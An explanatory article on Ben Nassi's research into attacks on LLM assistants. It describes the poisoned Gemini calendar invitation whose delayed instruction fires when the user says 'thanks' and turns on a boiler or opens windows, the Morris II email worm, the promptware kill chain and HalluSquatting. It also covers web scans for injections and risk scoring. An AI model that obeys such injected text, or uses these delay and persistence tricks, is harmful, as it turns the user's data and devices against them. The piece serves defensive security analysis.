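# Ben Nassi's warnings about AI assistants with access to email, calendars, tools and devices

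## Ben Nassi and how an AI assistant can be turned against its user

Ben Nassi is a computer security researcher at Tel Aviv University who studies attacks on AI assistants. He focuses on LLM-integrated applications, products in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the user's data and can call other software. One example is Google's Gemini, which can summarise a person's email, delete a calendar event or switch on a boiler. In 2025 Nassi and two colleagues showed that an attacker could get Gemini to do things like these just by sending the user a calendar invitation.

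Nassi earned his doctorate at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, did a postdoc at Cornell Tech and held a research fellowship at the Technion before joining Tel Aviv University's faculty in 2025, according to the biography for his Stanford seminar, *From prompt injection to Promptware*. Since 2022 he has also sat on the board for the Asian and European editions of Black Hat, a series of security conferences.

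Much of his earlier work concerned side channels, which are physical traces, such as light or vibration, through which a device leaks information. He and his colleagues recovered speech from the vibrations of a hanging light bulb. They also extracted cryptographic keys from video of a device's power light, which won them the 2023 Pwnie Award for best cryptographic attack. His Tel Aviv University staff profile, *Dr. Ben Nassi*, also lists a method for detecting drones that film people illicitly. Nassi's website lists several attacks on Tesla and Mobileye driver-assistance systems, some of which use "phantom" images that appear for a split second.

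Nassi still uses cars as a comparison when he talks about AI assistants. He thinks industry underrates the risk because it assumes that an attacker needs rare expertise, costly hardware and inside knowledge of the target. He wants researchers to understand how to secure LLMs before anyone builds them into cars and humanoid robots, where the damage may be to safety and not only to privacy, as he told a reporter for Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). He also gives application makers most of the responsibility for defence. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) points out that most users are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant.

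### Why an LLM follows a stranger's instructions

An LLM works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and an incoming email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay Nassi co-wrote, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) trace the whole problem to this architecture, which does not mark some text as trusted commands and other text as material to read. A sentence in an email that looks like an instruction can therefore steer the model much as the user's own request would.

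The programmer Simon Willison coined the name for exploiting this, prompt injection, in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that LLMs may never have equally complete protection, because they have no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

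Developers can still reduce the chance that an injection succeeds, for instance by training a model to prioritise privileged instructions over untrusted content, though *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites evidence that sophisticated injections get past such training. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

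In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application, who might talk a shop's chatbot into a discount or get a model to produce text its maker forbids. Indirect prompt injection, which appeared with *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) by Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and colleagues, makes the user the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for somebody's assistant to read them. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the research paper behind the essay of the same name, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out that this attack also scales, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. Images and audio can carry instructions too, which Nassi spoke about at Black Hat Europe in 2023.

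The harm an injection can do depends on what the application is allowed to do. A chatbot without tools can produce bad text, but an assistant with access to mail, a phone and a smart home gives an attacker many more options. Nassi and his co-authors call this threat promptware, meaning prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an LLM-integrated application by abusing its permissions and functions. On the website of the Gemini study, Nassi and colleagues distinguish promptware, the threat as a whole, from two techniques it can involve. Prompt injection is how an attacker gets in, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse, is a way to gain more power once inside. The definition of promptware excludes ordinary software exploits such as buffer overflows, even where the target contains an LLM.

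### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

Nassi wrote *Invitation Is All You Need!* with Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach. They attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app and Google Assistant, which by then ran on Gemini.

In all three, a coordinating model talks to the user, plans the work and assigns tasks to agents, components in which an LLM uses tools to carry them out. The calendar agent can list, create and delete events. The home agent controls lights, boilers and other connected appliances. To contain a compromised agent, Google's design allows only the coordinating model to start agents, and each agent keeps its working material private and returns only its output. The calendar agent therefore cannot give orders directly to the home agent, but it does return output to the coordinating model, and the attack used that path.

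The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains instructions for the assistant. The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar must be set to accept the invitation. (Andy Wen, a security director at Google, argued to Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting; they replied that some of the attacks had worked through email subjects or document titles.) At first, the invitation sits in the calendar like any other.

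Later, the user asks Gemini what is on their calendar this week. The coordinating model calls the calendar agent, which fetches the event titles and passes them back, including the poisoned one. The titles become part of the session's context, the running record that the coordinating model reads each time it produces a reply. The user may notice nothing odd on screen. In the version that Witts (2025) saw at Black Hat and described in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, the instruction was behind the calendar's "show more" button.

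The planted instruction takes effect only after the user says something common and polite, such as "thanks". Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay gets around a defence in some assistants, which settle their plan before they read untrusted material and cannot change it partway through. An instruction to start another agent immediately would therefore fail, but a conditional one stays in the context until the next turn of the conversation, when the assistant makes a new plan. When the user says thanks, the coordinating model reads the context again and starts the home agent, which turns on the boiler. In other runs, the same method switched the lights or, according to the study, opened the windows. Wired's reporter instead describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv flat. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had first used the delay against Gemini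 in February 2024.

The user only asked about the week and said thank you, which is why Nassi and colleagues half-seriously class the attack as "1/2-click", between needing one action from the victim and needing none. The attacker also didn't break into anything, since the home agent was permitted to run the boiler and the coordinating model was permitted to start the home agent. The fault was that they followed the attacker's instructions. Both the user's ordinary actions and the lack of a break-in matter in the argument over how serious such attacks are.

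According to Wired, the researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system with consequences in the physical world. They reported it to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google deployed defences before they published.

### Fourteen scenarios, eleven experiments

The boiler attack is one of 14 scenarios in the study, which sorts them into five classes by how much the poisoned text lets the attacker do.

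| Threat class | What the attacker reaches | Carried out | Argued only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive replies; spam | Phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information Gemini keeps between sessions | None | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events | None |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening windows; boiler; lights | None |
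| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming video over Zoom; leaking meeting titles; leaking email subjects | Worm |

The team reports experiments for 11 of the 14 scenarios described in the abstract as demonstrated. The other three are phishing, disinformation and a worm. The team inferred the phishing scenario from its spam demonstration, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied a link. It reasoned that an attacker could supply a link to a fake login page instead, and that people may trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. That is plausible, but the victim would also have to type in a password or card number, and nobody tested whether people would. The disinformation scenario is based on earlier work by Rehberger, who had planted a lasting false memory in Gemini, and the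 team included it for completeness. The worm is an untested extension of the email leak. An attacker who can extract contacts from someone's mail could send each of them the same poisoned message.

Public accounts gave a higher count. The abstract for the team's 2025 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, puts the number of exploits at 15 and lists launching a worm among the things attackers could do. Witts, reporting on the Black Hat version, also gives 15 but describes the worm as a possibility.

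The 11 that did happen also vary in severity. Streaming live video of the victim into the attacker's Zoom meeting is serious. The calendar leak consisted of six meeting titles. The email leak exposed a message's subject line but not its contents, although a subject line can reveal a lot (Witts mentions one about a $50 million funding round). The location came from the phone's internet address, which identifies a town or neighbourhood on the study's own scale. All the attacks in the last class work only on Android, where an assistant can launch other apps.

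Nassi and colleagues ran all their demonstrations on their own accounts and recorded them on video. This is good evidence that a product in everyday use would carry out these actions for an outsider, but it gives little indication of how often an attempt would fail against a stranger with different settings and habits.

In the study, the team calls all of these attacks targeted promptware, meaning that they are sent to a chosen victim. The team also expected two other kinds of attack. The first is untargeted promptware, left in public places such as a restaurant listing on Google Maps for any assistant to pick up. The second would attack assistants that process incoming messages without waiting for a question. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported an attack similar to the second in June 2026, in which prompt injection could reach Gemini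 through a phone's notifications.

### The email worm of 2024

The worm scenario is older, and it is how Nassi first became known for this kind of work. A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one out of text and named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The attack exploits retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which an assistant stores past emails in a database and looks up the relevant ones when it drafts a new message. The attacker sends a poisoned email, which the assistant stores in the database. When the user later asks for a draft, the assistant retrieves that email, and its text makes the model gather private details from other messages and copy the poisoned text into the draft. Once the message is sent, the recipient's assistant stores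 it and the cycle repeats. The attacker only has to be able to send the first email and doesn't need to know anything about the model or the database.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an email assistant they had written themselves and never released it against a real product. They loaded the assistant with the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, and the worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails generated. They also built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, which checks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It is less clear how fast such a worm would spread. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen (2025) summarises the later conference version and gives a super-linear rate, with each infected client compromising 20 others within one to three days.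 Schneier and colleagues call the spread sublinear in their 2026 essay. Both descriptions come from people who worked with Nassi, and neither is based on a live network.

*Not what you've signed up for* had already likened emailed prompts to worms and tried one on a mock mail program. Morris II added persistence through the database, and measurements. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who later joined Nassi on the kill-chain work, wrote in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) that it was "a natural extension of prompt injection" but still neat to see working. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* credits Morris II with establishing that such worms are feasible, and goes further by describing one that moves between different agent frameworks in production use with no human action. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) concerns another kind of threat, a worm that uses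 an LLM to devise a new attack for each machine it meets.

### Where Nassi has made his case

- March 2024: The worm paper drew press coverage, including Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* (2024). In Infosecurity Magazine's *Self-Propagating Worm Created to Target Generative AI Systems*, the researchers already urged designers to take the risk into account while designing such systems.
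- August 2025: Nassi, Cohen and Yair presented the Gemini attacks at Black Hat in Las Vegas and, on 10 August, at DEF CON. Nassi told Wired that "security is not being integrated at the same speeds of the LLMs".
- 7 October 2025: His Stanford seminar traced attacks from making a chatbot curse to starting a live video stream and transferring cryptocurrency without authorisation.
- January and February 2026: Nassi, Schneier, Oleg Brodt and Elad Feldman set out the promptware kill chain, a seven-stage description of an attack from entry to final harm, first in the research paper and then, on 13 February, in the essay for the policy site Lawfare.
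- 7 May 2026: He spoke at Bar-Ilan University. The abstract by Nassi (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, lists five stages, leaving out reconnaissance and remote control by the attacker.
- 23 and 24 June 2026: The conference programme from Stanford (2026) has Nassi giving the opening talk, again on the kill chain, and the next day chairing a session on countermeasures in which two members of Google's Workspace team described their defences against indirect prompt injection.

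## Is the risk of prompt injection underrated?

Nassi thinks industry plays down attacks like the calendar invitation because it wrongly assumes that an attacker must be a machine-learning expert with a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge of the target. Nassi and colleagues add that people overestimate the security of AI products already in use, that many academic attacks have failed to work on real products, and that few real attacks have become known.

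Their attack on Gemini needed no special hardware or inside access. Cohen told Wired that the team wrote its prompts in "plain English", and the researchers said that pretty much anyone could do the same. They hoped the attack would change minds about AI assistants, as the 2015 remote hack of a Jeep Cherokee had changed minds about connected cars.

Nassi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that, as of early 2025, LLM applications were more susceptible to promptware than to memory-safety exploits. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes data where it should not, and an attacker uses the error to take control. They present the claim as a belief and offer no count or comparison. It is plausible if "susceptible" refers to how little an attacker needs to know, since a calendar title was enough to start a boiler. They give no evidence that promptware harms more people than memory-safety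 exploits do.

### What the industry surveys asked

Nassi and colleagues cite two surveys to show that industry sees little risk. In the first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, which fits Nassi's point about overconfidence.

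The second, larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) rated it low or very low, and 17.2% high or very high. Only five people described an incident that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning, and two of them doubted it was deliberate.

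Neither survey included questions about prompt injection, so neither is evidence that industry underrates it. They covered attacks such as poisoning, where someone corrupts a model's training data, and evasion, where someone alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output. Grosse and colleagues released their survey in July 2022, two months before Willison named prompt injection.

Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried more, which suggests that some of the others were unworried because they knew less. But those who dismissed poisoning or evasion most often said that no outsider could reach the data. A follow-up study, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), likewise suggests that practitioners may worry little because their systems give attackers few openings. The practitioners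 may have been right about their own systems, but their answers are a poor guide to the risk for Gemini, because anyone who has a user's email address can put text in front of an assistant that reads the user's email.

### Google's reply

Andy Wen of Google told Wired that real-world prompt injection was "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws Nassi's team found. Wired reports no figure to support the claim that such attacks are rare. Wen's objection about the default calendar settings concerns only how the malicious text reaches the assistant. If Wen is right, fewer people were exposed to malicious invitations from strangers, but an attacker could still use an email subject or a document title.

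Google called the techniques "theoretical" in the statement it asked the team to print in the paper. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, in which Google thanks the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" and describes a high-priority effort to fix the problem. The team had also filmed the attacks working on the live product. "Theoretical" is fair only if it means that no criminal was known to have used the techniques.

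Johann Rehberger, who invented the delay the team used, told Wired that such attacks may take a hacker some effort, though he thought the work showed how serious they could be. The effort is compatible with what the researchers say about plain English, because somebody first has to learn how Gemini's agents pass work to each other and find wording that steers them, but the wording is then easy to copy.

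Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks to require more effort. They estimate that an attacker facing a full set of defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. They accuse industry of imagining that attacks have much the same requirements now. Their claim that anyone can carry out an attack therefore applies to Gemini in early 2025, and may not hold for a well-defended assistant.

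Nassi's team and industry largely agree on how often attacks happen, since the team itself lists the lack of real attacks among the reasons for industry's view. They disagree about what this implies. Attacks could be rare because prompt injection isn't profitable, or because criminals have not yet taken it up. Google does not seem to be relying on the first explanation. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". That is close to Nassi's position, so Google is a weak example of a company that ignores the risk.

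### The promptware kill chain

In early 2026 Brodt, Nassi, Schneier and a fourth colleague argued that "prompt injection" was already too narrow a name for the threat. They call these attacks promptware and propose a seven-stage "kill chain" for them, the security term for a breakdown of an attack into stages, any of which a defender might interrupt. They apply the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many cases include each stage, based on their case-by-case table.

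| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or standing instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and agents it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text outlasts the session, for example in a mailbox or the assistant's memory | 17 |
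| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to another agent, app, device or user | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The assistant does the damage, such as leaking data or running code | 36 |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Reconnaissance happens after the break-in rather than before, as in ordinary hacking, and the model does it from inside on the attacker's instructions. Command and control first appeared in October 2024, when a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a web page for new commands.

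The paper gives three totals for attacks that cross four or more stages. The total is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction, though fifteen is the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. The tables add up to 22, of which 13 attacks cross four stages and nine cross five. The share of attacks that cross at least four stages rises from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then.

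Brodt and colleagues take this as evidence that the threat is "not merely theoretical". It is good evidence that people can build such attacks against real products, sometimes cheaply. In 2025, researchers attacking Salesforce's AI agent showed that an attacker could spend $5 on an expired web domain that the software still trusted and use it to extract customer records. But Brodt and colleagues picked prominent cases, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to work on and publish, as well as the products' growing capabilities.

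The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm. The Gemini attack scores five because a poisoned invitation that stays in a calendar counts as persistence, and triggering the home agent counts as lateral movement. The theft of $47,000 in cryptocurrency from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024 scores only three. Brodt and colleagues call Freysa the first real financial loss caused by promptware, although it was a public contest in which players paid to try to persuade the agent to release its prize money. Most of the other cases they describe are demonstrations by researchers, and their table does not separate these from crimes.

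Demonstrations continued after the paper's cut-off. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026.

### The forecasts and HalluSquatting

In 2025 Nassi and colleagues forecast both untargeted promptware and zero-click attacks, which hit assistants that process incoming messages unprompted. The zero-click forecast has held up fairly well, though it was not a bold one. Brodt and colleagues list a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from June 2025, two months before Nassi's team presented the Gemini work. They also list one on Gemini Enterprise from December 2025, in which sharing a document or an invitation was enough to leak company data. Both attacks relied on the assistant retrieving the poisoned text in response to a query, so neither clearly matches the automatic kind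 that Nassi's team forecast. The attack through phone notifications in June 2026 came closer.

For untargeted promptware, the main confirmation came from Nassi's own group. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., July 2026) described HalluSquatting, an attack that exploits LLMs' tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to download a software project from the hosting site GitHub by name only. The full address also includes the owner's username, and a model without that information often makes one up. An attacker can work out which usernames models tend to make up, register one and put a poisoned copy of the project there. The assistant then fetches the copy, reads the attacker's text as part of the project and may run the attacker's code on the developer's computer, without the attacker ever having to contact the developer.

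Spira and colleagues first asked six models for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models got the owner wrong 92.4% of the time for ten recent projects, compared with 0.9% for five old and famous ones. The team attributes the gap to training data, since a model can't have learned about a project that appeared after its training ended. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the invented owner was a username that anyone could have registered.

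They then tested the whole attack, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs on coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf, with 20 runs for each combination of tool, model and attack. It succeeded in 40% to 100% of runs, with ten runs each, on OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, which are personal assistants that install add-ons called skills from an online marketplace. The lowest rate, 40%, was for OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 Codex, which read the add-on's scripts before running them and sometimes refused.

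The samples are small. Four successes in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and ten out of ten is consistent with any rate above about 69% (both at 95% confidence). All the full tests on coding tools used the same project, a program that makes Apple's AirPods work on other devices. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products.

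The weakness itself may last longer, because there will always be projects newer than a model's training data. Its effect depends largely on whether the assistant looks the project up. In one set of tests, Cursor's command-line tool gave the right address 93.4% of the time after a web search and the wrong one 99.1% of the time without a search.

For ethical reasons, the team published only harmless copies and added the malicious parts later on its own machines, so it never tested whether GitHub or the skills marketplace, ClawHub, would have caught a poisoned upload. ClawHub said that its automated security checks hinder such an attack. Spira and colleagues reply that other researchers have got past such checks and that one study found 824 malicious skills on the site. The team took control of its own test machines and argued that the method would scale. It did not build a botnet, a network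 of hijacked computers, despite the paper's title and SecurityWeek's headline, *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

HalluSquatting shows that untargeted promptware can work, by a different route from the restaurant listings that Nassi and colleagues had imagined. But the same group predicted this kind of attack and then built it, which does not show that criminals will build one too.

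The companies' replies to the team are better evidence of the industry's attitude than the old surveys. Ten companies replied, and seven rejected the report as out of scope, ineligible for a reward or not a flaw in their product. GitHub wrote that the issue "does not present a security risk" because letting people register unused names is normal. OpenAI and Anthropic cited rules that exclude problems with model outputs. Google filed a bug with its product team, the coding tool Cline said it would consider warnings, and ClawHub agreed that invented names were a risk and began looking at ways to reserve the most likely ones.

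Companies use reward programmes to decide which reports to pay for, so a rejection does not prove that a company's engineers think the danger is small. Anthropic and xAI both directed the team to separate addresses for problems with model behaviour. Nassi could still fairly say that a problem that falls outside every programme's rules may go unfixed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Two large scans of the public web in 2026 tested Wen's "exceedingly rare" claim. In the first, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the archive, about eight pages in every million contained one.

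Many of these were not attacks in Nassi's sense. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and some 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The most common wording is just an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to test whether such injections work. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and smaller models reading plain text did so most often. When given the page's structure, the models followed them between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time.

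Those rates are far below the ones for HalluSquatting, probably because most injected text on the web is crude and not aimed at a particular product, whereas researchers adapt their attacks to the product they are testing. Low success rates in the wild are therefore only weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail.

In April 2026, Google published its own scan of the same archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and text meant to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete the user's files, but Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to succeed. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them at scale.

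That broadly supports Wen. Yet the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication. Google says there were few attacks earlier because AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably, even when an injection worked. More capable assistants are more worthwhile targets, and attackers can use AI to cut costs. This is a reason to interpret the low numbers as a delay, as Nassi would. But Google gives no total behind the 32%, so the rise could be from a very small base. The headline of Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* is stronger than the findings justify.

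Security companies have found cases with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first sighting of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Setting up such a site is an attempt at theft, but it does not show that any agent paid.

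The two scans searched public pages for known phrases, so they would miss prompt injections with unfamiliar wording and could not cover private inboxes or calendars, where Nassi's team planted its attacks on Gemini. Google and other companies that run those services are much better placed to count attempts there.

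## Nassi's call for threat analysis before deployment

Nassi told Wired in 2025 that LLMs were about to control humanoid robots and partly or fully self-driving cars. He wants researchers to understand how to secure LLMs before that happens. The number of attacks on today's assistants is a poor guide to what will happen once LLMs control these machines.

The argument for analyzing threats before deployment is stronger for a car than for a calendar, because a crash can't be undone the way a deleted event can be restored. Companies often release software and patch it later, but that may not work for LLM assistants because prompt injection has no complete fix in current LLMs. A company that discovers the danger after launch may have to remove the feature.

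Tomer Weingarten, chief executive of the security company SentinelOne, made a similar forecast in Axios' *Hackers are coming for AI in the physical world* (2026), warning that the models behind self-driving cars and humanoid robots would become prime targets within a year. His company sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. Nassi's evidence does not cover cars or robots, since the only physical effects his team got from Gemini involved household appliances.

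### The Jeep comparison

Nassi and colleagues compare their work to the Jeep Cherokee hack, a remote attack on an unmodified car that Charlie Miller presented at Black Hat in 2015. They also credit two academic studies of car security, from 2010 and 2011. The hack is a good example of the delay Nassi wants to avoid, because researchers had published on the danger up to five years earlier. The episode is evidence that a live demonstration can change minds in an industry, but it doesn't show that earlier analysis would have prevented the hack.

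The team also borrows the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. A TARA lists threats, scores each for impact and likelihood, and combines the scores into a risk level. Organisations normally use it to protect their own assets, but Nassi and colleagues use it to protect the product's user. They don't explain at length why they chose a car standard, but it suits their purpose because car makers have to consider injury as well as lost money and data.

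Nassi doesn't ask for such an analysis to be compulsory, either in the paper or in the Wired interview. The paper offers a method and urges companies to deploy defences. In a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, Yair's employer, SafeBreach, said the results required swift action. In their Lawfare essay, which is partly for policymakers, Brodt and colleagues call for a move from "reactive patching to systematic risk management", but don't propose a legal duty.

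Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 came closer to proposing a requirement. Their account of the meeting, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), argues that accountability requires developers to model threats and trace causes and effects before anyone signs off a system. It also notes that any legal duty would be hard to assign. The EU's AI Act already requires technical documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it assigns these duties to roles such as provider and deployer. One agent may combine a model, add-ons and services from several companies, and it is unclear which of them would have to analyse the whole. The experts also ask when a single certification is enough and when an agent needs continuous checks, for example because its maker has connected it to new tools.

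### How the analysis works

The first step is to decide whom to protect and from whom. The user in the Gemini study is a private individual who uses the assistant to read email, arrange meetings and run home appliances. The assets to protect are the user's personal data, devices, the apps the assistant controls, and what the team calls "mode and mood", which covers the user's live image, voice, location and mental state.

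The possible attackers include a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer, an obsessive fan, and a boss or spouse who wants to know where the victim is. The team assumes none of them is an expert in attacking machine learning. Some know the victim personally, so they could get past a calendar setting that accepts invitations only from known senders.

Next, the team scores the impact of each attack on four scales. The highest of the four scores counts as the attack's impact.

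| Impact | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight effect on mental health | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Significant effect on mental health, or negligible effect on the home | Attacker learns the user's town or neighbourhood |
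| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | Effect on the home that could lead to further harm | Important data leaks, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Threat to life | Sensitive data leaks, such as emails, or attacker records the user live |

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. An average below 0.6 is "very unlikely", and the higher bands start at 0.6 ("unlikely"), 1.2 ("moderately likely"), 1.8 ("likely") and 2.4 ("very likely"). The last two columns below give the scores for the attack that opens the victim's windows, before and after the team's proposed defences.

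| Factor | Scores 3 | Scores 0 | No defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layperson | Group of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | None, or public | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Months | 3 | 0 |
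| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **2.5** | **1.17** |

The team also calls this score "practicality", a better name because it measures how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry one out. An attack can therefore be rated "very likely" even if Google is right that such attacks are exceedingly rare.

The third step is to look up the risk in a matrix.

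| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Without defences, the windows attack has an average likelihood score of 2.5, which is "very likely". Its impact on privacy is critical because somebody could photograph the user through the open window. This makes the overall risk critical too. The team rates the danger of a burglar climbing in as severe.

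The last step is to score the attack again with defences in place, which gives the residual risk. The impact stays critical, but the average falls to 1.17, or "unlikely", and the risk drops to medium.

### Where the 73% comes from

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. SafeBreach repeated the figure as a finding about LLM personal assistants in general, although Nassi's team had analysed only Gemini's assistants.

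The text of the paper lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes ten of 14, or 71%. The 73% figure probably comes from the paper's table, which has two entries for video streaming. Counting both gives 11 of 15. The double entry might also explain why Nassi and colleagues counted 15 exploits in their conference talks. Leaving out the three scenarios that the team never carried out doesn't lower the figure, since eight of the other 11 are rated high or worse, which is also 73%.

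The design of the impact scale matters more. Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated "very likely" and the other, phishing, is "likely", so any threat with at least a moderate impact is rated high risk or worse. The team rates the impact of turning on the lights or the boiler as moderate because its safety scale starts at moderate, even for a negligible effect on the home. It rates both threats as minor on cost and disruption. If they were also minor on safety, they would be medium risks, and the share of threats rated high or worse would fall to eight of 14, or 57%.

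The figure is a share of the outcomes the researchers chose to list, not the chance that a user will come to harm.

### How much risk remains after defences

With defences, the team rates six of the 14 threats as medium, four as low and four as very low. It based these ratings on its estimate that a bypass would take expert skill, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work, not on attacks against a defended assistant. It gave the same six scores to all five classes of attack, although it says only one of the five proposed defences works against tool misuse, while all five work against attacks that start another agent. The proposed defences overlap only partly with the ones Google says it deployed, so the ratings do not measure Gemini's safety today.

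The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in scoring. With defences, the windows attack averages 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor that isn't already at its maximum would raise the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely" and makes the risk high again. One more point each would also return video streaming, the worm, and the leaks of emails and meetings to high. These results are calculated from the paper's tables, since Nassi and colleagues don't report how sensitive their ratings are. The rating without defences is much less sensitive, since the windows attack could lose seven of its 15 points and still be a high risk.

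Bruce Schneier's comment on the Gemini paper gives one reason to doubt the low scores. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), he wrote that there are infinitely many prompt injections "with no way to block them as a class". If so, an attacker might find a new wording without months of work. His objection applies mainly to defences that try to recognise malicious text, and less to fixed rules about what an assistant may do after reading outside material.

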